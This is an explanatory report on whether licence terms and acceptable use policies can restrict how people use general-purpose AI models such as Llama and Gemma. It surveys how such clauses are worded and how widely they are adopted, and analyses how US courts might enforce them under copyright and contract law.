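# Can purpose restrictions bind general-purpose AI models after release?

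## What does it mean for a purpose restriction to bind a model?

A purpose restriction is a rule that allows or forbids the use of something according to what the use is for. For example, a charity may accept a gift that it can spend only on scholarships, and a hospital may hold blood samples only for diagnosis. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) attach similar rules to models that can write letters, computer code and legal drafts, forbidding uses such as weapons development, fraud and harassment. Whether such a rule changes what people do with a model depends partly on what they receive.

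### General-purpose models and their weights

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question or an image, and produces an output. Most current models learn from examples instead of following instructions a programmer wrote. They consist of layers of simple connected units, and training improves their outputs by adjusting numbers called weights, which set the strength of each connection. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

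The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a variety of tasks. Narrow AI does one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. The European Union's AI Act makes much the same distinction. As quoted by the European Commission, it says a general-purpose model "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can form part of many other systems. *General-purpose AI models*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes them more simply as models that people can deploy for various purposes.

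Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission uses a proxy. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), the guidance covers models that were trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and can generate language, images or video. This test does not depend on what people use the model for.

Other people can also adapt a general-purpose model to jobs its developer never planned. They do this by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on material from a new field. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a general model trained further on a large collection of radiological images.

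Users reach these models by two main routes. They can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, or they can send requests over a network to a hosted model, which stays on servers that the provider or its cloud partner controls. Bengio and colleagues divide access into seven levels, from models no outsider can use to models whose weights, training data and code anyone may download for any purpose. For purpose restrictions, the most important difference is between hosted and downloadable models, because a developer cannot recall weights once they are public. More than half of the general-purpose models on the market in 2025 were open-weight, according to *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, published by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body.

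### Three carriers of a restriction

A developer can make a purpose restriction a condition of the licence to copy, run and modify a model's weights. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, which covers an open-weight model, requires users to follow the separate *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. That policy prohibits planning or developing activities that risk death or bodily harm, including military uses and warfare.

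An acceptable use policy can also apply without a licence. People who use a hosted model never receive the weights, so they need no permission to copy them, and the policy becomes part of the terms of service instead. Databricks, which offers other developers' models on its platform, publishes a table for customers that lists a licence and a use policy for Llama 3.3. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the table lists a usage policy and "N/A" for the licence.

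The same model can even come with different rules depending on how a user gets access to it. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Dawid_M asked what the terms allowed an amateur to build with Gemma 4, one of Google's models. The answer was that Google's terms of service and its Prohibited Use Policy applied, because Dawid_M was using the model through Google's own service rather than downloading the weights. People who download the weights get them under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no list of forbidden purposes. Google dropped the custom terms that had governed earlier versions, according to noze's *Gemma 4 moves to Apache 2.0*.

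Purpose-bound access, the remaining carrier, takes effect before the user receives anything. The provider gives access to people it has checked, for a purpose they have stated, and can withdraw it. AlphaGenome, a Google model that predicts the effects of DNA sequences, comes close to this. Applicants ask Google for the weights and confirm that the information they supply is correct and current, and the terms forbid use on behalf of a commercial organisation. AlphaGenome is an imperfect example because it is a specialist tool, and because Google cannot switch off an applicant's copy of the weights.

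### Five conditions for binding

To bind is to change what people do. For some users the wording alone is enough. The account of Gemma's new licence by noze treats it as a matter of compliance first and of product second, which makes sense for a firm whose lawyers read the terms before its engineers install anything. A fraudster employs no such lawyers. Between those two, how far a restriction binds depends on five conditions:

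1. The restriction reaches the person who is using the model. A contract holds those who agreed to it, and a model may pass through several hands before it gets to a downstream user, who had it, or something built from it, from someone other than the developer.
2. People can tell from the wording what the restriction forbids.
3. Someone is in a position to notice a breach.
4. A breach has a consequence, such as a closed account, a lawsuit or public embarrassment.
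5. Someone can stop the use.

Either of the last two can occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse. A court might award damages against a company that keeps running the model on its own servers. A provider might immediately cut off an anonymous account, and the owner might only have to open another.

All five conditions are matters of degree. A provider that logs every request will notice more violations than a developer who relies on tip-offs, who will in turn notice more than one who gives people nowhere to send them. But meeting some conditions well does not make up for failing another. A clause may be clear, reach the right person and carry heavy damages, yet achieve little if nobody outside the organization using the model learns what it is used for.

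A restriction binds meaningfully if someone who wants to do what it forbids, and who understands how the arrangement works, has a reason to hold back or cannot continue. This can vary by user, since the same clause may restrain a bank but not a fraud ring.

Meta's clause on military use applies to anyone who takes Llama 4 under the licence, and they also promise not to "allow others to use" the model for the listed purposes. The wording is open to dispute. It lists military uses as an example of activities that risk death or injury, so an army that wants help with its payroll could argue that the clause doesn't cover it, and Meta could argue the opposite. Meta provides an email address for reporting breaches, which helps only if somebody knows of one and writes in. Bengio and colleagues note that download sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but determined ones can still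 find copies elsewhere. The clause therefore reaches users fairly well, but Meta is poorly placed to detect breaches or stop them, and a careful contractor has far more reason to obey than a secretive one.

### Why generality hides purpose

A tool built for one job has much of its purpose built into its design, so a chess program needs no clause forbidding its use in weapons. But people can still put a narrow tool to a new use. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give an example in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, in which medical researchers train a model to detect depression from recordings of volunteers' speech, and an insurer or a company that assesses job interviews later obtains it. The model still performs the same task, but in a different setting. This change of purpose is serious, but easy to describe and recognise. A rule that reserved the model for clinical diagnosis would be clear,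 and a recruiter who ran it on interview recordings would plainly be breaking it.

A general-purpose model also has no fixed task. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2024) uses the example of phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that lures the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click, as honest colleagues' emails do every day. The harm is in the web page or attachment, which the person requesting the email need not show the model. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary emails too.

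In their other cases, too, harmful and legitimate requests can look the same. A would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology, which students and drug companies ask too. Pupils may type the same question whether they are cheating or revising. A propagandist can request accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading frame afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content on social media did 50 times as much as false content to increase vaccine hesitancy.

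Many developers try to build their restrictions into the model itself by training it on human feedback to refuse what their policies forbid. Meta's technical report on Llama 2, as quoted in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), lists crime, hateful content and unqualified advice as risks this training should reduce, and the same categories appear in the model's use policy. But a refusal can depend only on what is in the request. If a fraudster and a marketing department send the same request and it doesn't reveal the sender's purpose, the model either helps the fraudster or turns away the marketing department.

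Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, in which the output is objectionable whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children and memorised passages of copyrighted text. They first included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example after a reader objected that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured agreed. In their revised view, a developer may reasonably refuse to generate any nudity because the burden on innocent users is bearable, whereas nobody would accept a ban on generating emails.

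*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, grants many of its points but argues that its claim is too broad. It holds that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of deployment, and that it takes judgement to tell which. For purpose restrictions, the important distinction is whether a clause describes a kind of output or a kind of situation. Llama 4's policy has both. Its ban on child exploitation material largely describes an output, and training a model to refuse is a sensible way to help enforce it. Its ban on military use describes a situation, and a translated weather report is the same text whether a soldier or a journalist uses it.

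Evidence of purpose has to come from outside the individual request, chiefly from who the user is, what else they have asked for and what happened afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor think that reviewing an account after the fact is much easier than judging requests one at a time, because an account may hold hundreds of requests and because an actual attack, such as a disinformation campaign built from the model's text, is a sign of intent. They add that the threat of suspension or prosecution might deter some people, though in 2024 they found little reliable evidence on how well such monitoring worked. Their examples concern models that answer one request at a time. Bengio and colleagues describe AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser and a memory. An agent that writes the email, builds the false login page and collects the passwords leaves a record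 in which the purpose is hard to miss, but a cautious fraudster can still split up the work and keep the incriminating part away from the model.

### Purpose limitation and secondary use

Lawyers faced the problem of shifting purposes in the handling of personal data long before general-purpose models existed. Secondary use means using data, samples or a model for a purpose other than the one for which it was collected or made. Purpose limitation is the data-protection principle that restricts secondary use. Its standard statement is Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), or *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. Medical research has a related rule based on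 participants' consent. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would extend purpose limitation to trained models.

The principle depends on what counts as "incompatible", which the law partly defines. Archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research and statistics do not count as incompatible if the organisation applies the safeguards the regulation requires. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, guidance from the ICO, its data-protection regulator, lists ways a new use can qualify, including fresh consent from the person concerned and a place on a statutory list of compatible purposes. The EU is revising its own wording. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that member states had agreed a position on simpler data rules, and a Council presidency paper proposed text under which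 scientific research would count as compatible with no additional test.

Article 5 also requires the organisation that decides how to use the data to be able to demonstrate that it complies. Meta's policy for Llama 4 has no equivalent duty. Users agree to a list of prohibited uses, and other people may report them for violations. The regulation can require more because it starts from a named purpose, such as a clinic's reason for taking a blood sample. The developer of a model that drafts contracts, translates poems and corrects code has no such purpose to name, so most use policies allow everything except the uses on a list.

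## What do licences and use policies forbid?

Lists of forbidden uses came to AI models through software licences. The most common licences for shared code, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, do not restrict what the code is used for. A behavioural-use licence, which its supporters also call a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), releases a model or code on condition that the recipient avoids listed uses. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) dates the first proposal for such a licence to 2018.

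### From a proposal to Llama and Gemma

Programmers had tried to restrict how people use software before. The licence for JSON, a format for exchanging data, requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil". Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, point out that most users can persuade themselves they are doing nothing evil.

Their paper, first circulated in 2020, argued for more specific conditions. A developer who feared misuse could publish ethical guidelines, which nobody could enforce, or withhold a model, as OpenAI did when it released only a small version of its language model GPT-2. They proposed licences as a way to release a model with enforceable limits on its use, and wrote sample clauses to show what those limits might be. From an ethics charter, the Montreal Declaration, they derived a promise not to help spread "untrustworthy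 information, lies or propaganda". From fact sheets on five specialised models, they derived much narrower rules. One model, trained to forecast weather on data from the north-eastern United States, performed badly elsewhere, so its clause forbids using it to forecast weather outside that region.

The weather clause is easy to follow because it is based on a known weakness in a single-purpose tool. The lists of forbidden uses later adopted for general-purpose models more closely resemble the propaganda clause.

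BLOOM, a language model from an international research collaboration called BigScience, was released in 2022 under a licence that lets people build on the model but forbids them to use it to break the law, spread verifiably false information or predict whether somebody will commit a crime. McDuff and colleagues explain that such licences, known as OpenRAIL, restrict only how people use a model and require every copy to carry the same restrictions. Stable Diffusion, which turns text into images, came out the same year under similar terms, and its popularity made text-to-image the most common type of model under a behavioural-use licence. Meta's Llama 2 followed in 2023 and Google's Gemma in 2024. Both companies wrote their own lists of forbidden uses, and Meta added commercial conditions that an OpenRAIL licence would not allow.

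### One licence, clause by clause

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still govern the versions before Gemma 4, let people use, copy, modify and distribute Gemma "only in accordance with the terms". People accept the terms by using the model. The terms also cover "model derivatives", which include fine-tuned versions and any new model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly. The outputs themselves are not derivatives, and Google claims no rights in them, so a poem written by Gemma carries no restrictions.

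The terms for Google's Gemma models incorporate by reference a separate list of forbidden uses, the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*. In the policy, Google reserves the right to update the list from time to time, so it can change after someone has downloaded the weights. Google also reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms, but this right is useful in practice only for copies on servers it controls.

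Anyone who passes Gemma on, or offers it to others over a network, must include the use restrictions in their own agreement with the recipient as "an enforceable provision". They must also tell the recipient about the restrictions and supply a copy of Google's terms. Meta asks for less with Llama 4, chiefly a copy of the licence, an attribution notice and the words "Built with Llama" displayed prominently. The drafting alone does not determine whether a court would enforce restrictions passed on in this way, or whether each recipient would keep passing them on.

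Google may end the agreement if the user breaches any term, and the user must then delete every copy of Gemma and its derivatives. Llama 4's licence has much the same rule. The model licence that Contractor and colleagues drafted goes further by letting the licensor use instructions built into the software to disable it, notify everyone the misuse affected, and post a notice of the violation on its website for a year. Neither Google nor Meta included the public notice, though it is probably the easiest of these penalties to impose.

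### Three wordings of one ban

Licences often agree on a subject but not on where its edges lie. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, set out the clauses on harassment from three of them:

- BigScience forbids people to use its model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others".
- Llama users may not "engage in, promote, incite, or facilitate" harassment, abuse, threats or bullying.
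- Gemma's policy forbids generating content that "may harm or promote the harm of individuals or a group", and gives hateful content and methods of bullying as examples.

All three clauses cover a campaign of abusive messages against a schoolteacher, but they differ on milder cases. Read literally, the BigScience licence forbids a restaurant critic from using BLOOM to sharpen a hostile review, because the review disparages the chef, perhaps deservedly. Llama's clause doesn't mention disparagement, and Meta deals with defamation separately, under deception. But the word "facilitate" could extend Llama's clause to a company whose software other people use for bullying. Gemma's clause covers content that "may" do harm, so a user could break it unintentionally, even if nobody is harmed.

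### What the lists contain

For *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Kevin Klyman, a researcher at Stanford and Harvard, collected the policies that 30 developers had in April 2024 and sorted their contents into 127 categories. The table shows some of his counts alongside examples from Llama 4, which Meta released a year later.

| Type of prohibition | Example from Llama 4 | Policies with an explicit ban, out of 30 |
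|---|---|---|
| Illegal acts | Terrorism, human trafficking, "any other criminal activity" | 30 |
| Harm to persons | Harassment, unlawful discrimination in jobs or credit, self-harm | 26 (harassment) |
| Weapons and warfare | Military uses, espionage, illegal weapons | 7 (weapons) |
| Unlicensed professional advice | Practising law, medicine or finance without a licence | 8 (medical advice) |
| Training competing models | No ban, but a model trained on Llama's outputs must have a name that begins with "Llama" | 22 |
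| Excluded users or regions | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users; for models that handle more than text, people and companies based in the EU | Not counted |

Clauses that depend on a number or an official status are the easiest to apply. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, forbade automatic posting of generated content on any public site where more than 100 people might see it. The ban on unlicensed practice relies on existing registers of doctors. Meta's size limit counts a company's users in the month before Llama 4 came out, so a firm that passed 700 million later needs no special permission. This limit has little to do with purpose, however, since it keeps the largest technology companies from using Llama without Meta's permission.

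Other clauses are unclear even to users who want to comply. Llama 4's ban on activities that risk death or injury extends to uses related to "critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". This clearly covers using the model to steer a crane, and might also cover using it to answer passengers' questions about bus times. Policies on misinformation also vary. Some developers ban it outright, while the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which makes the Falcon models, forbade only verifiable falsehoods spread in order to cause harm.

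A clause can also be clear but too broad. Llama 4 users may not "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", but safety researchers do this when they test a model's safeguards. Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers with use policies gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. More careful drafting can avoid this problem. One kind of clause in the seven licences that McDuff and colleagues compared in 2024 forbids medical advice from an unaccredited system, but makes exceptions for supervised internal research and for use under a medical professional's oversight. Nearly all the other bans in those licences had no exceptions.

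### Policies for hosted models

Eighteen of the 30 developers Klyman studied did not release their model weights. Their policies typically allow them to limit a user's queries or close an account. The number of forbidden uses they list ranges from 12 for Perplexity to 46 each for OpenAI and Cohere and 69 for Anthropic. These figures are a poor measure of strictness, because Klyman counted only the uses a policy mentions explicitly, and a general ban on illegal content covers many uses that a short list omits.

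Developers that publish their weights named 24.5 forbidden uses on average, against 20 for other developers, although they have less control over what users do. Klyman offers several explanations. Many of these developers copy a long standard list from a Responsible AI Licence, and those with no policy are left out of the average. He also suggests that a long list may burden these developers less, because they often cannot enforce it against individuals.

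What a developer forbids depends partly on its product and its government. Eleven Labs, which makes synthetic voices, banned tricking people into revealing passwords. Baidu and DeepSeek banned content that subverts state power or overthrows the socialist system, in wording taken from Chinese regulations. Nine start-ups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, prohibited political uses such as campaigning and lobbying, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not. More policies named misinformation (26) than child sexual abuse material (21), which Klyman takes as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability.

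Cloud companies that sell access to several developers' models have to deal with each developer's list of banned uses. Klyman measured how often two policies match, meaning that both ban a use or neither mentions it. Anthropic's policy matched those of the other developers on Amazon's cloud in fewer than 60% of categories. The published policy may not apply to large customers, who can negotiate their own contracts. Developers also change their policies. In January 2024, OpenAI reportedly removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses to make partnerships with armed forces easier.

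### How many models carry restrictions

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, provides the best evidence on how far behavioural-use licences have spread. McDuff and colleagues found 209 model repositories with RAIL licences there in September 2022, about 1% of those with any licence. By January 2024 there were 41,700, or 24%.

McDuff and colleagues (2025) examined 1.7 million repositories, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Behavioural-use licences covered 12.1% of the models, and open-source licences covered 61.5%. McDuff and colleagues describe this as increasing adoption of behavioural-use licences, and the number of models under them did rise, to roughly 78,000 (12.1% of 650,000). But their share had halved in little more than a year, unless the two studies sorted licences differently.

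Neither figure is good evidence of how many developers chose to restrict use. A hobbyist who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and uploads the result has to keep its licence, so one popular model can add thousands of repositories to the restricted count. The same researchers built an online tool that gives better evidence of deliberate choices. It lets a developer assemble a licence from 10 mandatory clauses and 15 optional ones. In 14 months people used it to make 308 licences, not counting obvious tests. The most common type allowed research use only, and about half the users added optional clauses. Bans on deception, lawbreaking and malware were the most popular, while bans on uses that risk death or injury were the least popular. McDuff and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to imagine a text generator hurting anyone.

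### Who still restricts use in late 2026

In 2025 the same study listed Llama, Gemma, Falcon, MiniMax-01 and Tencent's Hunyuan-large among the restricted models. Mistral, IBM's Granite, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi had open-source licences without such clauses. DeepSeek had placed restrictions on its V3 model but released the later R1 under a plain MIT licence. Stable Diffusion's restrictions were dropped for a time and then reinstated.

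The two largest American companies that had released models under restrictive licences have since loosened their terms. Google switched to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4 in April 2026. It said in *Gemma 4* (2026) that developers needed autonomy, control and clear licensing, and that Gemma models had been downloaded more than 400 million times. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model for people's own computers, also under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called the licence a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old".

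Competition is a likely reason. *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) presents Muse Glimmer as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese rivals such as Kimi K3. In October Meta released the weights of a far larger model, Muse Spark Open. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) says that without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

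Muse Glimmer's licence is weak evidence of how Meta will treat its strongest models. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reports that Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training and checked it against an internal risk framework. The restrictions on Llama 4 and earlier versions of Gemma also remain, and Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* separately lists prohibited uses for its medical models.

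### The case for restrictions and the open-source objection

Contractor and colleagues argue that a licence can establish norms while legislation catches up, and that it signals that the owner takes its ethical responsibilities seriously. A licence also gives notice of what is forbidden, so firms that vet the terms of their software will often comply without being sued. Klyman agrees that businesses will probably comply, and adds that most users have no interest in forbidden content. If someone breaks the terms, the developer has grounds to withdraw permission, though supporters do not expect a licence to stop a determined criminal.

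The open-source movement objects to use restrictions on principle. One of the four freedoms that define free software is the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open source, which does not allow a licence to discriminate against people, groups or "fields of endeavor". According to McDuff and colleagues, the Initiative's definition of open-source AI rests on the same principles. A licence that excludes armies is therefore not open source, even if everyone else may copy the model freely. The OSAI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, marks Llama 4's licence as one the Initiative does not recognise.

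There are practical objections too. The GPL, a widely used free-software licence, forbids anyone who passes the code on from adding restrictions, so developers cannot put GPL code under a behavioural-use licence. A developer who combines components with different lists of banned uses will probably have to obey the stricter list. The blog post *Behavioural use licensing won’t fix the negative impacts of AI* adds that bad actors will ignore the terms, that poor wording may discourage useful work, and that most of the harm may be done by the time an owner discovers a breach. It asks who would decide what counts as "untrustworthy information", and recommends treating powerful models more like medicines, with supervised trials before wide release.

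Supporters of behavioural-use licences accept some of these criticisms. McDuff and colleagues agree that the licences are not open source, use the name RAIL to keep the two apart, and present the clauses as an option for developers who want them. To address vague wording, they propose standard clauses that can be adapted to particular fields. Contractor and colleagues concede that a licence nobody enforces could become a way of looking ethical, and suggest public lists of violations and volunteer lawyers to pursue them. They compare their requirement to pass on the restrictions to the GPL's requirement to pass on its terms, but the GPL only sets conditions on how people share software and lets them run it for any purpose.

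The supporters' best reply is that a restricted release gives the public more freedom if the developer would otherwise keep the model private. Researchers who had used these licences told McDuff and colleagues that they felt torn between sharing their work and worrying about its misuse. The argument works well for a cautious university laboratory, but it has become harder to make for Google since Gemma 4.

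Supporters and critics of the restrictions both expect law-abiding users to take them most seriously. Supporters see this as the benefit, but critics object that a careful firm may give up a harmless project. Google gave a similar reason for changing Gemma's licence, saying that developers could now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service".

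## Would a court enforce the terms?

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, conclude that most terms developers place on their models would be hard to enforce in the United States, especially for open-weight models. When they wrote, no developer had asked a court for damages or an injunction over its model's terms, and they worked out how such a case might go. A developer could try several kinds of claim, which an invented case helps to tell apart.

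Company A releases the weights of a language model under a licence that forbids impersonating real people and requires anyone who redistributes the model to pass on the same restrictions. B clicks to accept the licence, downloads the weights and reposts them under Apache 2.0, without the restrictions. C, a marketing firm, finds B's copy and uses it to write advertisements for a diet pill in the names of real doctors.

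### Why an open licence needs copyright

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute a work. A software licence permits others to do some of these things, and the author can attach conditions. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the conditions in an open-source licence are enforceable through copyright. Someone who breaks them loses the permission, and any further copying is infringement.

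This would help A, because an author can sue an infringer without proving that they had an agreement. A could sue B for reposting the weights and C for copying them, even though C never saw A's licence. B had no permission to offer the weights under Apache 2.0, so B could not give C the right to copy them.

Even if A has a copyright, it might not be able to enforce it against every breach. Courts treat some clauses in a licence as conditions of the permission and others as separate promises, and breaking a promise leads only to a contract claim. In a later case about the game World of Warcraft, another appeals court held that breaking a term is infringement only if the term is connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. A rule about redistributing the weights has that connection, but a ban on impersonating doctors may not, because impersonation isn't one of those rights.

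### Who is the author of a model's weights?

Henderson and Lemley doubt that a developer has any copyright in its model's outputs, because American law requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office applied this rule to AI outputs and compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. If somebody asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the model determines the rhymes and wording, so the poem has no legal author. If anyone could claim the poem, it would be the user, not the developer, and most developers' terms give users whatever rights exist in the outputs anyway.

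Much the same reasoning applies to weights. Engineers choose the training data and method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers, and nobody decides what any particular number should be.

Copyright also excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, traces this rule to *Baker v. Selden* (1879), in which the Supreme Court held that the copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system did not cover the system. McCabe argues that weights belong in the same category because they make a program work and express nothing to a reader.

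A could reply that weights resemble object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Courts protect object code even though people can't easily read it, and B copied the whole weights file. But object code is a translation of instructions that a programmer wrote, and Henderson and Lemley point out that weights aren't translated from any such human text.

They also consider whether A owns something close enough to the weights to do the same job:

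- **The training data.** Copyright can cover a collection if somebody selected or arranged its contents creatively. Most developers gather web pages that belong to other people and filter them automatically, and a model does not reproduce the selection. A developer would also hesitate to argue that its model is an adaptation of its training data, because authors who are suing AI companies say exactly that.
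- **The software that runs the model.** Programmers wrote it, so it probably has copyright protection. But it is fairly simple, and B and C can run the same weights with other software.

In 2023, Meta acted as though it had a copyright in its Llama model, sending takedown notices over unofficial copies. It gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices.

If model weights are not copyrightable, as Henderson and Lemley argue is likely, a developer cannot enforce an open licence by threatening to withdraw permission to use them, because users never needed that permission.

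### What B agreed to and C did not

A still has a contract with B. American courts enforce online terms fairly readily, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, looks at how a company presents them. It enforces terms that people must click to accept, but not terms merely posted on a website. A notice beside a sign-in button falls between the two. Like A, Meta and Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, require a click before anyone can download from their official pages.

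A company's terms may not bind people who never sign in. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), Meta sued a firm for scraping (automatically copying) Facebook and Instagram pages. The court rejected the claim that the firm had broken Meta's terms, because the firm could see the public posts without an account. Atkinson (2025) says in *Putting GenAI on Notice* that website owners' bans on scraping are only loosely enforced because it is not always clear when they bind a visitor.

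C has no contract with A. If A had a copyright, A could enforce it against C anyway, because copyright binds everyone. Courts have sometimes held that terms attached to a particular object or piece of software bind whoever has it next, much as a right of way binds each new owner of a field. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would work for AI outputs, partly because the developer probably has no property for the terms to attach to. The same objection applies to weights. To succeed against C, A would probably need evidence that B and C had planned the repost together.

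Passing on the restrictions properly would not have solved A's problem either. If B had put them into its own agreement with C, as Google's terms for earlier Gemma models require, C would have made its promise to B, not A, and B may have no interest in enforcing it.

A's claim against B is therefore the stronger one, but it may be worth very little. Damages for breach of contract compensate the other party for its losses, and in this case the doctors and the customers bear the losses. A reader commenting on *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"*, a post on the Indian intellectual-property blog SpicyIP, expected damages for breaking an acceptable use policy to be zero in most cases, because the harm usually falls on somebody other than the AI company. A could still seek an injunction ordering B to take the copy down, but the order would not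 remove C's copy.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

B could also argue that federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, A's state-law contract claim. The Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and it can do so even for material that copyright does not protect. Otherwise a company could use a contract to claim facts and ideas that Congress deliberately left free for everybody. A could therefore lose its copyright claim because weights are not copyrightable, and then lose its contract claim because it is equivalent to a copyright claim.

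Most courts decide whether a claim is equivalent to copyright by looking for an "extra element", something the plaintiff must prove besides copying, adapting or distributing. They disagree about whether the agreement itself is enough. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a ban on commercial use that was packaged with a telephone-directory database. It reasoned that a contract binds only its parties, while copyright applies to everyone. Many other courts have followed it.

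The Second Circuit, in New York, took a different view in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions through an intermediary. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of service. The court rejected the claim because Genius was in effect trying to control reproduction of the lyrics, which is a matter for copyright law. B would therefore have a stronger defense in New York than in Chicago.

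A federal judge in California, William Alsup, added a broader argument in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). X, the social network formerly called Twitter, had sued Bright Data for scraping and selling public posts. Alsup found that enforcing X's terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law in several ways. X's users had given it only a non-exclusive licence to their posts, but X was trying to exclude others from them. Its terms would also have removed the defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission, and would have restricted material nobody owns, such as user names and counts of "likes". *Contractual Override* (2025), a paper on contracts that set aside copyright's limits, notes that the Copyright Act makes an owner's exclusive rights "subject to" a series of exceptions.

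Alsup's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it could influence even those that follow *ProCD*. The judges in *ProCD* never discussed whether the contract obstructed the purposes of copyright, although the parties had raised the issue.

McCabe also wants courts to scrutinize these contracts more closely. He argues that AI companies use standard terms to gain exclusive control over things deliberately left outside copyright protection, and that judges should hesitate before enforcing such terms automatically, though he does not consider the contracts illegitimate.

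### Bans on harm and bans on competition

Henderson and Lemley think responsible-use terms, such as bans on fraud or malicious code, are more likely to survive preemption than bans on competition. A clause against impersonation protects people's privacy and their control over their own names, which are not copyright interests. Even Alsup accepted that copyright does not displace state privacy laws.

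Henderson and Lemley test this with a hypothetical disinformation campaign. A group uses ChatGPT, without logging in, to write replies to strangers' social media posts, and OpenAI sues the leaders for breach of contract. The group has only copied and displayed text that OpenAI does not own, which favours preemption. But OpenAI could answer that it objects to the purpose of the display and the damage to the company, and that the copying is incidental.

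An advertising case gives some support to this answer. The clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch used a photograph of surfers in a campaign, named them, and sold the same shirts they were wearing. The surfers sued, and their claim survived because the company had done much more than republish a photograph.

Even clauses about misconduct can overlap too much with copyright law. The image-generator company Midjourney once threatened to collect money from users who cost it money by knowingly infringing someone else's intellectual property. Henderson and Lemley think a court would probably treat a suit under that clause as essentially a copyright claim. They expect specific terms that have little to do with copying to hold up best, and vague ones to face more scrutiny. Wording such as Gemma's ban on content that "may harm" people may therefore be harder to enforce.

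This distinction makes it hard for A to enforce the licence against either B or C. B broke the clause on copying and redistribution by reposting the weights without the restrictions, but that clause is the part of the licence most likely to be preempted. C broke the ban on impersonation, which a court is more likely to enforce, but C never agreed to it.

Bans on competition are more vulnerable. Most developers forbid people to use a model's outputs to train a rival, a technique called distillation. In 2023, Stanford researchers showed how easy distillation could be by building a small model called Alpaca from an open-weight Llama model and answers collected from an OpenAI model. A suit over such training would closely resemble Genius's failed claim against Google, since the developer would be using its terms to control copies of text it doesn't own.

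Competition law may also work against the developer. Companies can usually refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious of companies that deal only with customers who promise not to compete. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court refused to enforce a software copyright because the licence contained a 99-year ban on developing competing products. Henderson and Lemley add that developers look hypocritical when they defend training on other people's work as fair use and then forbid others to train on their models' outputs.

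Bans on commercial use fall somewhere in between. A licence that is free only for non-commercial use is rather like charging businesses a fee, and most courts will enforce a promise to pay. Alsup's reasoning is less helpful to the developer, because he counted X's wish to profit from the data against X.

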